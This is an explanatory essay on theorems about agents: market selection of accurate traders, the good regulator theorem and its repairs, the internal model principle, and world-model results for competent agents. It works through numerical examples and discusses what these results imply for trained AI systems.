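The result degrades more gradually for some errors than for others. Wentworth and Lorell note that their theorem extends to nearly optimal policies. If the two-room machine always stays where it is and comes within 0.01 of the best possible value from either room, the rooms' values can differ by at most 0.01. Small mistakes therefore matter little when the stakes are larger. Narrow gaps in an agent's preferences also matter little. An agent that can't choose between the egg and the album, but takes the egg as soon as we add ten cents, is close to an expected-utility maximizer. If no amount of money would settle the choice, the approximation fails.

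We can partly check the premises on an existing system by offering it money pumps and by slightly improving options to look for gaps in its preferences. It is harder to find out whether its preferences are about outcomes, its own actions or whole histories, because many different utility functions fit any finite set of choices. For systems that nobody has built yet, the claim that the premises hold is a prediction about what training will produce.

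## Market selection and the claim that accurate traders survive

Coherence theorems describe agents that avoid certain losses, but they don't model the process by which losses are supposed to eliminate other agents. Economists have included one such process in their theorems, the transfer of money between traders who bet against each other.

### From profit-making firms to accurate investors

Many economic models assume that firms maximize profits and that investors hold correct beliefs, although plenty of real firms and investors don't. Armen Alchian suggested in 1950 that firms which make profits survive and firms which make losses disappear, however their managers reason. Milton Friedman, in the same 1953 book that defended unrealistic assumptions, wrote that this natural selection "helps to validate the hypothesis" of profit maximization. In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied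 the idea to investors. According to this market selection hypothesis, investors who forecast well should gain wealth at the expense of the rest, and prices should come to reflect their forecasts.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Alchian claimed less than Friedman did. Selection can only work on behaviour that somebody already practises, and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who believe in profit maximization because of natural selection should model that process rather than assume its result.

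In economists' models of firms, the maximizers didn't always survive. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximizes the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually. Firms that keep more money in reserve have a chance of surviving forever.

### Betting on a fair coin

The hypothesis holds up better for investors. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows why, using a market with only two possible events. The traders have logarithmic utility, so doubling their spending always adds the same amount of utility. Each round, each trader spends a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two events in proportion to how likely they think each one is.

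Suppose two equally patient traders each bet $50 on a fair coin. The first believes the chance of heads is 0.5 and puts $25 on each side. The second believes it is 0.6 and puts $30 on heads and $20 on tails. The winning bets share the $100 in proportion to their size. After heads, the first trader has $45.45 and the second has $54.55. After tails, the first has $55.56 and the second has $44.44.

Heads therefore multiplies the second trader's wealth, relative to the first's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. These factors don't change as the traders' wealth becomes more unequal, because both always face the same odds. One head and one tail multiply the second trader's relative wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a loss of about 2 per cent a round. If 100 rounds produce 50 heads, the second trader ends up with 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 times as much as the first.

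Relative entropy gives this rate directly. It measures how far a set of beliefs is from the true probabilities. For each event, we take the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the believed one, and then average these logarithms using the true probabilities:

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204

A trader's relative entropy is zero only if their beliefs are exactly right. If both traders are wrong, the one with the larger relative entropy falls behind at a rate equal to the difference between the two entropies.

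| Second trader's probability of heads | Relative entropy | Typical wealth relative to the first trader's after 100 rounds | Rounds for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.98 | about 3,500 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.61 | about 140 |
| 0.6 | 0.0204 | 0.13 | 34 |
| 0.7 | 0.0872 | 0.0002 | 8 |

Doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the decline about four times as fast, so a trader with a small error loses very little for a long time. Over any fixed number of rounds, the loss grows gradually with the error. But the theorem is about the limit, where even the trader who believes 0.51 loses everything to the accurate one.

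Luck also matters at first. The second trader will be ahead after 100 rounds if at least 56 of them are heads, and the probability of that is about 14 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, the probability that the second trader is ahead is less than one in a thousand.

### Why high expected returns are not enough

In 1990 and 1991, Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that overconfident traders might survive because they take more risk and so earn higher expected returns. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and a winning bet returns twice the stake. An accurate trader puts 60 per cent of their wealth on heads and the rest on tails, for an expected gain of 4 per cent a round. An overconfident trader who puts 90 per cent on heads and 10 per cent on tails has an expected gain of 16 per cent. But heads multiplies the overconfident trader's wealth by 1.8 and tails multiplies it by 0.2,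 so over a long run this trader typically loses about a quarter of their wealth per round, while the accurate trader typically gains 2 per cent. The overconfident trader's higher expected return comes from a few extremely lucky sequences of tosses.

DeLong and colleagues replied to this kind of worry that individual overconfident traders may fail, but the group survives because a few are lucky. Blume and Easley answer that this works only with infinitely many traders, because in any group of fixed size the lucky ones eventually fail too.

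### Why patience matters and attitude to risk does not

Attitude to risk did matter in an earlier theorem, a 1992 result that Sandroni (2000) starts from in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*. If traders all follow the same savings rule, those who maximize expected logarithmic utility end up with all the wealth. If nobody does, the winners need not be the most accurate forecasters. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and winning bets again pay double. A cautious trader who knows this may put only two-thirds of their savings on heads. A bolder trader who wrongly believes the chance of heads is 75 per cent, and bets 75 per cent of their savings on it, is closer to 80 per cent, the proportion that makes wealth grow fastest.

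Sandroni let traders choose how much to save as well as how to bet, and found that accurate forecasters prosper if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to a much wider class of economies. Their result requires complete markets, meaning traders can bet on every event that could affect them, and limits on how large or small total wealth can become. Under these conditions, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives.

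We can combine the two in a survival index, ln β − I, where I is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs and β is the weight the trader gives to next round's utility relative to this round's. A trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher index. With logarithmic utility, β is also the fraction of wealth the trader saves. Suppose the accurate trader in the fair-coin market saves 95 per cent each round and the trader who believes 0.6 saves 98 per cent. The extra saving raises the log of the inaccurate trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's by 0.0311 a round, and the false belief lowers it by an average of 0.0204. After 100 rounds, the inaccurate trader will typically be almost three times as rich as the accurate one, and the price of a $1 bet on heads will be moving towards 60 cents.

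The proof explains why attitude to risk drops out. The trader who believes 0.6 is practically certain that about 60 per cent of a long series of flips will be heads, and so will gladly sell claims to money in all the other cases in exchange for more money in that one. When the traders have made every exchange that benefits both, their marginal utilities (the value of one more dollar of spending) satisfy

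u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = K × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × p₁/p₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are what they spend after t rounds, K is a constant, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave in advance to the flips that occurred. If the traders are equally patient, the right-hand side typically grows about 7.7-fold in 100 rounds and has no upper limit. The first trader can't spend more than the whole economy has, so u₁′ can't fall to zero. So u₂′ must grow without limit, which happens only if the second trader's spending falls toward zero.

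The shape of the utility function affects only how fast the second trader's spending falls relative to the first's. If they start with equal spending and have logarithmic utility, with marginal utility 1/c, the second typically spends 0.13 times as much as the first after 100 rounds. If both are much more cautious, with marginal utility 1/c⁴, the ratio is typically 0.60 after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 1,000.

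We could measure people's patience and beliefs, and list the bets open to them, before knowing who will survive, so the theorem does more than restate its premises. But the theorem assumes that every trader maximizes expected utility, including those who vanish. The trader who believes the probability is 0.6, for example, is coherent and never accepts a sure loss. The theorem is about which beliefs survive among such traders, so it gives no reason to think that selection produces expected-utility maximizers.

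### When traders cannot bet against each other

In incomplete markets, traders with false beliefs can take over the market. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient traders can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every round. The accurate trader knows this, but the optimist always expects their money to triple.

Each trader's utility is proportional to the square root of what they spend, and they value next round's utility at about 35 per cent of this round's. Each should therefore save a fraction of their wealth equal to one-eighth of the return they expect. The accurate trader saves 2/8, or 25 per cent, and the optimist saves 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Both traders' savings double, so for every dollar they had, the accurate trader has 50 cents in the next round and the optimist has 75 cents. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds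 less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten rounds.

With a return of only 2, the accurate trader prefers to spend more now and disappears from the market as a result. This choice isn't a mistake, so a trader can do as well as possible by their own standards and still not survive.

The optimist survives despite this error because nobody can bet against it. If the traders could buy and sell a ticket that paid only when the asset tripled, the accurate trader could sell such tickets to the optimist and never have to pay out. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, since the optimist is certain of something that never happens. But their 2006 paper has a more complicated version without this feature, in which completing the market eliminates the optimist.

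Optimism isn't always an advantage. With logarithmic utility, the expected return doesn't affect saving, so the two traders would stay equal. With some other utility functions, people who expect a low return save more to make up for it. Blume and Easley show in a 2002 draft of *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that pessimists can then win. Attitudes that made no difference in complete markets therefore help decide who survives in incomplete ones.

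Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove more generally that whenever a trader survives in an incomplete market, some false beliefs would have let the same trader survive too. In such a market, different beliefs can lead a trader to make exactly the same trades, so selection cannot separate them. Suppose people can bet only on whether it will rain. A trader who is badly wrong about how many dry days will be sunny bets just like an otherwise identical trader who is right, and does equally well.

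The theorem therefore depends on completeness. We can check this assumption by listing the events that matter to the traders and asking whether, for each event, some combination of available assets pays out in that event and no other. Two assets are too few to do this for three possible kinds of weather. Real markets offer no bets on many events, so the theorem applies at most to the beliefs that traders can bet on.

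The result also depends on the limit on total wealth. Suppose the accurate trader in the fair-coin market has logarithmic utility, and the trader who puts the probability at 0.6 has square-root utility, which makes the inaccurate trader more willing to put off spending. If the economy grows by more than about 4.2 per cent a round, that willingness outweighs the false belief, and the inaccurate trader takes over.

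### From markets to training

The theorem applies most directly to AI systems that trade and reinvest their profits. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies markets in which different learning programs compete, and defines a program's regret as how much more its log wealth would have grown under the best fixed bet in hindsight. The difference between two programs' regrets equals the change in the logarithm of their wealth ratio. In the fair-coin market, this difference is typically 2.04 after 100 rounds, so the ratio of the higher-regret program's wealth to the other's falls to 0.13 (e^−2.04) times its starting value.

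A program can learn well and still lose all its wealth. A Bayesian program updates the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses. If the list includes the truth, a program whose regret grows only with the logarithm of time will lose everything to the Bayesian program. If every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian program loses to any program whose average regret goes to zero, though this may take a long time. In one simulation, a coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, and the closest hypothesis on the Bayesian program's list was 80 per cent. The Bayesian program held half of the wealth about half of the time for the first 10,000 rounds, but had almost nothing in the second half of a million-round run.

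Easley and colleagues stress that these results depend on gains that compound. When each round's payoff is instead added to the earlier ones, as in many models of auctions and online pricing, slower learners may keep earning money indefinitely.

Training a model is a different process, although relative entropy appears there too. The first stage of training usually penalizes a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next piece of text. If that text records a fair coin flip, a model that predicts heads with probability 0.6 has an average penalty 0.0204 higher than one that predicts 0.5. Training therefore puts pressure on the model to predict accurately, and this pressure is the same size as in the market.

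Gradient descent, the usual training method, has no equivalent of traders' wealth shares. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters of one model to reduce the penalty on the current examples, so a false belief doesn't make the model lose wealth to more accurate rivals. Training changes the belief only if the penalty on some training example depends on it, or if the belief shares parameters with something else that training changes.

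Situations that never come up in training are like events that nobody can bet on. For example, training the two-room machine only from Left gives no reason to prefer either of the two policies that never leave that room. Similarly, gradient descent need not remove a policy that would make an AI agent commit serious mistakes in situations absent from training, because the policy never incurred losses for those mistakes.

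A false belief could even help a model score well, as optimism helped the trader who saved more. If an agent overestimates its chance of solving hard problems, and failed attempts aren't penalized, it will try problems that an accurate agent would give up on, and will sometimes solve them. Training on the results would favour the overconfident agent. To find out whether training favours or discourages a particular belief, we have to look at which situations it included and what it penalized there. This is harder than listing the assets in a market, because nobody has a complete list of the situations that a deployed system will meet.

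## The good regulator theorem and the claim that control requires a model

Many people think that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If so, we could infer something about the inside of an AI system from its performance alone. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the usual authority for this claim. It is a paper from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby offered their theorem as the basis for a "theoretical neurology" and concluded that nobody could still doubt that the brain models its environment.

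### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, the state of the system, S, and the regulator's action, R, together determine the outcome, Z. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, for example, S is the bird's flight, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about S.

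A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy of Z:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and about 1.58 bits when three outcomes are equally likely. It doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which is optimal by this measure.

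The proof has two steps. The first shows that an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, where A is at least as likely overall as B. Always taking the action that leads to A would make A more likely and B less likely, which would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal.

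Second, an optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it. The simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state, so R is a function of S.

For example, let S and R each be 0, 1 or 2, with the three states of S equally likely, and let Z be the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. Suppose a regulator takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2, so that Z is 0 in both, but tosses a coin to choose between actions 0 and 1 in state 0. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes action 0 in state 0, Z is always 0 and its entropy is zero.

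### What Conant and Ashby call a model

The improved regulator takes a different action in each state, so anyone who sees its action can work out the state, and it seems reasonable to say that the regulator tracks the system. If instead Z = R, the system has no effect on the outcome. The entropy is then zero only if the regulator always takes the same action, so any regulator that responds to the system does worse.

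| | Z = (S + R) mod 3 | Z = R |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal action in state 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An optimal action in state 1 | 2 | 0 |
| An optimal action in state 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What the action reveals about the state | everything | nothing |
| Is R a function of S? | yes | yes |

Conant and Ashby define a model as a mapping from the system's states, S, to the regulator's actions, R. "Always take action 0" is such a mapping, so by their definition a device that ignores the system is a model of it.

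The definition also fails to separate good regulators from bad ones. With three states and three actions, there are 27 regulators that never act at random. All of them are functions of S and therefore models, but only three are optimal in each example. The proof establishes that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random, and the claim that a good regulator is a model then follows from the definition.

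Conant and Ashby were aware of this danger. After discussing several possible definitions, they remarked that one could make practically any assertion true, including their title, "simply by adjusting the definitions". They still thought their own definition picked out a case worth stating. They also conceded that unnecessarily complex optimal regulators are not models, so the word "every" in their title is wrong even by their definition.

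### Regulators with imperfect information

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first removes the assumption that the regulator knows the state S. The regulator instead receives an observation X, which may be only partial evidence about S, and maximizes expected utility. Its best action then depends only on the posterior distribution P(S|X), the probability of each state given X. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best after both.

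Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for minimizing entropy. Entropy is harder because the best action after one observation can depend on what the regulator does after the others. For example, if the regulator always makes Z 0 after one observation and 1 after another, Z is still unpredictable overall. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves that the result also holds for entropy, even when chance affects the outcome.

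The original result therefore still holds when its idealizing assumptions are relaxed, but Harwood stresses that it concerns only behaviour. A regulator that acts as if it had calculated the posterior may simply have a table with an action for each observation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make a similar point about noughts and crosses. A program could predict every position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and they think it is unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

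### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth then proves a different theorem, which others have called the "gooder regulator" theorem. In this version, the regulator has to store information before it learns which task it will face.

Suppose a night operator inspects a pump and leaves a note for the morning operator, who can't see the readings. If the pump is faulty and keeps running, it will break down at a cost of $100,000. Stopping it for repairs costs either $20,000 or $50,000, and nobody knows which until the morning. Here S is whether the pump is faulty, X is the night's reading, M is the note, Y is the cost of stopping, and R is the decision to stop or run the pump. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault, multiplied by $100,000, is more than the cost of stopping.

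| Reading | Probability of a fault | Best decision if stopping costs $50,000 | Best decision if stopping costs $20,000 | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and cool | 10% | run | run | A |
| Loud and cool | 30% | run | stop | B |
| Quiet and hot | 30% | run | stop | B |
| Loud and hot | 60% | stop | stop | C |

The proof has four steps:

1. Readings with the same posterior call for the same plan, where a plan gives a decision for each possible cost. The two readings that imply a 30 per cent chance of a fault are an example.
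2. If the tasks are varied enough, readings with different posteriors call for different plans. Wentworth's condition is that for any two different posteriors, there must be at least one value of Y for which the best actions differ. Here, a cost of $20,000 separates 10 per cent from 30 per cent, and a cost of $50,000 separates 30 per cent from 60 per cent.
3. The morning operator has only the note and the cost to go on. Readings that call for different plans therefore need different notes, and so do readings with different posteriors.
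4. Storing information is costly, so the note contains no more than it must. Readings with the same posterior therefore get the same note.

Each posterior then has exactly one note. Anyone who knows the code can turn the note into a probability and back, and in this sense M is a model of S.

### Why the variety of tasks is decisive

If stopping always cost $50,000, running the pump would be the right choice for all of the first three readings. The shortest adequate note would contain only "run" or "stop", and would not record whether the chance of a fault was 10 or 30 per cent. The model would no longer include that distinction because no task requires it, even though the pump, the readings and the operators' competence would be unchanged.

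Adding tasks helps only if they require different plans for probabilities that the existing tasks treat alike. Suppose a fifth reading implied a 40 per cent chance of a fault. Neither cost lies between $30,000 and $40,000, so the best plan and the note would be the same as for 30 per cent. Adding a hundred possible costs between $70,000 and $90,000 would not change this. To force the night operator to record every possible probability, there must be a possible cost between the dollar amounts that correspond to any two of them.

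The other conditions matter too. If the night operator already knew the cost, the note would only have to give the decision. If paper were free, the note could contain the raw readings, which hold more information than the posterior, though the posterior could still be worked out from them.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem determines what information the regulator stores but not its form. The three notes could read "10 per cent", "30 per cent" and "60 per cent", or "run it", "stop it only if that costs $20,000" and "stop it". The second set contains the same information but looks like a list of instructions rather than a description of a pump.

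Mistakes that cost little on average can also persist. If the operators treat 10 and 30 per cent as the same, they lose $10,000 each time this leads to the wrong decision. But if stopping costs $20,000 on only one morning in a thousand, distinguishing the two saves at most $10 a night on average, and an operator who is very good but not perfect may never do it.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a related result for agents that are good on average rather than optimal. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen, and the event has a 75 per cent chance after one history and a 25 per cent chance after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories will win half its bets on average, when it could have won three-quarters, so it falls a third short of the best possible success rate. If the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, it falls only 2 per cent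 short. An agent known to be within 5 per cent of the best on such pairs must remember the difference between the histories in the first case, but need not in the second. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. Other theorems go further and show how to recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's choices.

### The internal model principle

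The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a separate result in control engineering with a similar slogan. Suppose a room loses 2 degrees an hour, and a heater adds half a degree an hour for every degree that the room is below its target. The room will settle 4 degrees below the target, where the heater adds heat as fast as the room loses it. To remove this error, the heater needs a stored value that rises while the room is too cold and is added to the heater's output. Once the room settles at its target, the stored value stays at 2 degrees an hour without any further error signal.

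This memory is a model in the sense that it reproduces the disturbance, a constant loss of heat. To cancel a loss that rises and falls in a regular cycle, the controller would need a part that can produce the same cycle by itself. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) describes how the principle divides an engineer's work into two tasks, building in a model of whatever generates the disturbances and making the whole system stable.

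As in Wentworth's repair, the heater needs a model because it must handle a range of possible conditions. If the room always lost exactly 2 degrees an hour, a fixed output could cancel the loss. The heater needs the memory because the loss could be any constant amount. But it only has to model the pattern of the disturbance, not the room.

Wonham and others later proved a more abstract version. *The Internal Model Principle*, an introduction for AI safety researchers, explains that this version assumes the controller runs without outside input whenever the system is in a desired state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, call this a strong assumption. For example, if random draughts keep disturbing the room, the heater may have to keep reacting to hold the temperature within a target range. To show that the controller models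 the environment in particular, the proof also assumes that each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate in practice.

### How researchers use the theorem now

In 2024, Harwood counted more than 1,700 citations of Conant and Ashby's paper. The Santa Fe Institute included it in a collection of foundational papers on complexity, where Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* relates it to modern information theory.

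Some authors still take the title literally. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) cites the theorem for the claim that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an argument for machine consciousness that uses the theorem, but grants that regulation requires an internal model and says that even a thermostat contains one. A reader of Harwood's generalization took the opposite view, that a thermostat controls a room without modelling anything. Both views can be right if they use "model" in different senses.

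*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) is more careful. It notes that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system, which modern agents lack, and instead relies on a newer theorem from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper calls an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable situations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with it in this set and treat the list as the agent's belief about its environment. These beliefs always update consistently with what the agent senses.

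The theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial. Since their theorem covers both cases, they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone who designs a regulator must begin by building a model. The theorem is also an equivalence, so if a device has a model in this sense, we can infer only that it regulates.

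### Five questions about the original theorem

We can establish part of the original theorem's premises without relying on its conclusion. If we know how states and actions produce outcomes, we can measure the entropy of the outcome Z, find that it is minimal, and infer that each state leads to a single outcome. But the further conclusion that each state leads to a single action mostly restates the assumption that the regulator has no unnecessary randomness.

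The theorem's conclusion depends on how it defines a model. If we instead require that the regulator's action reveal the system's state, the conclusion fails when the outcome is just the action (Z = R). Wentworth and Harwood showed that the conclusion does not depend on perfect information. Virgo and colleagues changed the definition of a model, but their version still counts trivial models.

The result weakens gradually where randomness affects the outcome. A regulator with nearly minimal entropy can take harmful random actions only rarely, but it can choose at random between equivalent actions with any frequency. We could check the premises on a simple device, but Li and colleagues consider the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

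### Five questions about the repair

The repair does better on the first question because, without looking at what an agent stores, we can find out which tasks it faces, when it learns about them and how much it can store. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* objects that the result follows obviously from the known fact that the posterior is the smallest summary of the evidence that loses nothing relevant. Wentworth accepted this criticism fully for the original theorem and partly for the repair. But a short proof need not be circular, and the pump example shows that we can use the result to work out which distinctions a note must contain without reading it.

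The variety of tasks forces the regulator to keep a model. Nayebi's results show that this conclusion weakens gradually with other sets of tasks and with agents that are less than optimal. The first distinctions the agent no longer has to keep are those that matter least to performance.

The premises are harder to check on a trained AI system. We could treat a language model's training data as X, its weights as M and a user's request as Y. The requests are extremely varied and arrive after training. But language models can reproduce passages of their training text, so they store more than the minimum. This leaves at most the weaker conclusion, that their weights contain enough information to work out the posterior. Even that holds only for the parts of the world where different beliefs would call for different answers to some request, and where training made the model answer well.

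## World-model theorems and what competence at many goals implies

The good regulator theorem and its repair are about how a regulator's actions or memory depend on the state of its surroundings, whereas a newer theorem is about how the surroundings respond to actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough goals, an outsider who knows only those goals and the agent's choices can work out roughly how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. This is the reverse of planning, which derives choices from a goal and a model of the world.

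The theorem bears on an old dispute in AI over whether intelligent agents need internal representations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that they don't, because the world is its own best model. Researchers have since trained many capable agents without giving them an explicit model. Richens and colleagues conclude that any such agent that can handle a wide range of long tasks must have learned a model anyway.

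### The assumptions and the bound

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in and never chooses at random.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step, or at some future time. Longer goals put these in a sequence, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a series of repairs, each of which has to work, or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

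The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible chance is 60 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. By Theorem 1, for any n greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

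|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/45), or about 0.097, when n is 51, and at most about 0.031 when n is 501. In this theorem, a world model is a complete set of such estimates. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design, and it doesn't require the agent's preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

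### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the two-room machine has a faulty switch. When it tries to switch from Left, it reaches Right 30 per cent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. We can learn this number by giving the machine goals and watching only its first move.

Each goal involves 25 attempts to switch from Left, with the machine returning to Left after every success. The machine can either begin with "switch" and then succeed at most k times, or begin with "stay" and then succeed more than k times. Its first move commits it to one side. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

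| Limit k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 81% | stay |
| 6 | 34% | 66% | stay |
| 7 | 51% | 49% | switch |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | switch |

A perfect machine begins with "stay" for every limit up to 6 and with "switch" from 7 onwards. The changeover limit, 7, is the median number of successes, which is always close to 25P. Dividing it by the 25 attempts gives an estimate of 0.28 for P.

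An imperfect machine can sometimes pick the less likely side, but only where the two sides are close. If δ is 0.1, the less likely side must be at least 90 per cent as likely as the other, which happens here only when k is 7. Higher failure rates leave more room:

| Failure rate δ | Limits at which the machine may change over | Possible estimates | Largest error | Bound in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
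| 0 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 7 or 8 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 8 | 0.24 to 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 5 to 11 | 0.20 to 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The bound is much larger than the actual errors because this part of the proof uses an inequality that covers any distribution, not just the binomial. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues also prove a tighter error bound of order δ/√n + 1/n. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for switching from Left and one for landing in the required room, and the first move adds one more, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51.

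Rare outcomes are the first to disappear from the recovered model. If the switch worked less than 2.7 per cent of the time, 25 attempts would more likely than not all fail, and a perfect machine would choose exactly as if the switch never worked. With 250 attempts, the threshold falls to about 0.28 per cent. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with imperfect performance or a limited horizon need not learn about improbable transitions. In a real system, these could include rare accidents.

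### How close the premise is to the conclusion

In a finite world where every state is reachable, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach any state, so a goal such as "get to Right at some point" requires no knowledge. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that moving at random is also optimal for the goals in this proof once the agent has made its first move. This is because the goals have no deadline and only the attempts to switch from Left count. To be competent at these goals, an agent therefore only has to pick the more likely side at the start.

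Harwood, Faustino and Altair (*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, 2026) describe competence at this class of goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, and say that the class "feels unnatural". Written out in full, a goal with 25 attempts offers a choice among 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sequences of successes and failures. However, the proof needs only about n such goals for each transition, although the theorem as stated assumes competence at every goal up to depth n.

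To establish the premise directly, we would compare the machine's first move at each limit with the side that is really more likely. That comparison would already show us that its choices switch in the right place, which is the conclusion. Watching the machine carry out its attempts would not help either, because we could get the 30 per cent by counting the successes, without looking at its choices.

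The theorem tells us more when the evidence of competence comes from goals other than the ones it covers. If an agent has succeeded at a large and varied sample of long tasks, we might infer that it would also do well at the theorem's goals, and the theorem then implies that we can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. But no theorem supports this inference from ordinary tasks to peculiar ones.

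The bound shrinks as n grows because the premise requires a more exact ability, not because longer goals extract more information from the same ability. With 250 attempts and a δ of 0.1, the machine has to switch at a threshold very close to 75, so it must in effect estimate the probability to within about half a percentage point.

### Short-sighted agents

If n is 1, the bound gives no useful information, and Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues shows that this is not a weakness of their proof. The theorem concerns an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next step, with no guarantee about longer goals. Such an agent's policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

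For example, if we ask the two-room machine to be in Right at the next step, it will press "switch". This shows that switching from Left is at least as likely to work as staying, but switching could work 30 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. It might even never work, since every choice is optimal if staying never works either. The proof likewise uses the fact that if all actions have identical effects, every policy is optimal for short-sighted goals, whatever those effects are.

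Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need world models only if they pursue several subgoals over more than one step. But the number of steps may not be what matters. An agent's single-step choice between pressing "switch" and entering a lottery with a known 25 per cent chance of winning would show whether the switch works more than 25 per cent of the time. A series of such choices, with different odds, would locate the switch's actual success rate of 30 per cent. The original proof uses repeated attempts, instead of lotteries, to measure such rates.

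### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained ten agents separately for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

At every depth, the agents failed some goals completely, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agents' average regret was at most 4 per cent. The table below gives some of the average errors.

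| Steps of experience | Asking about goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

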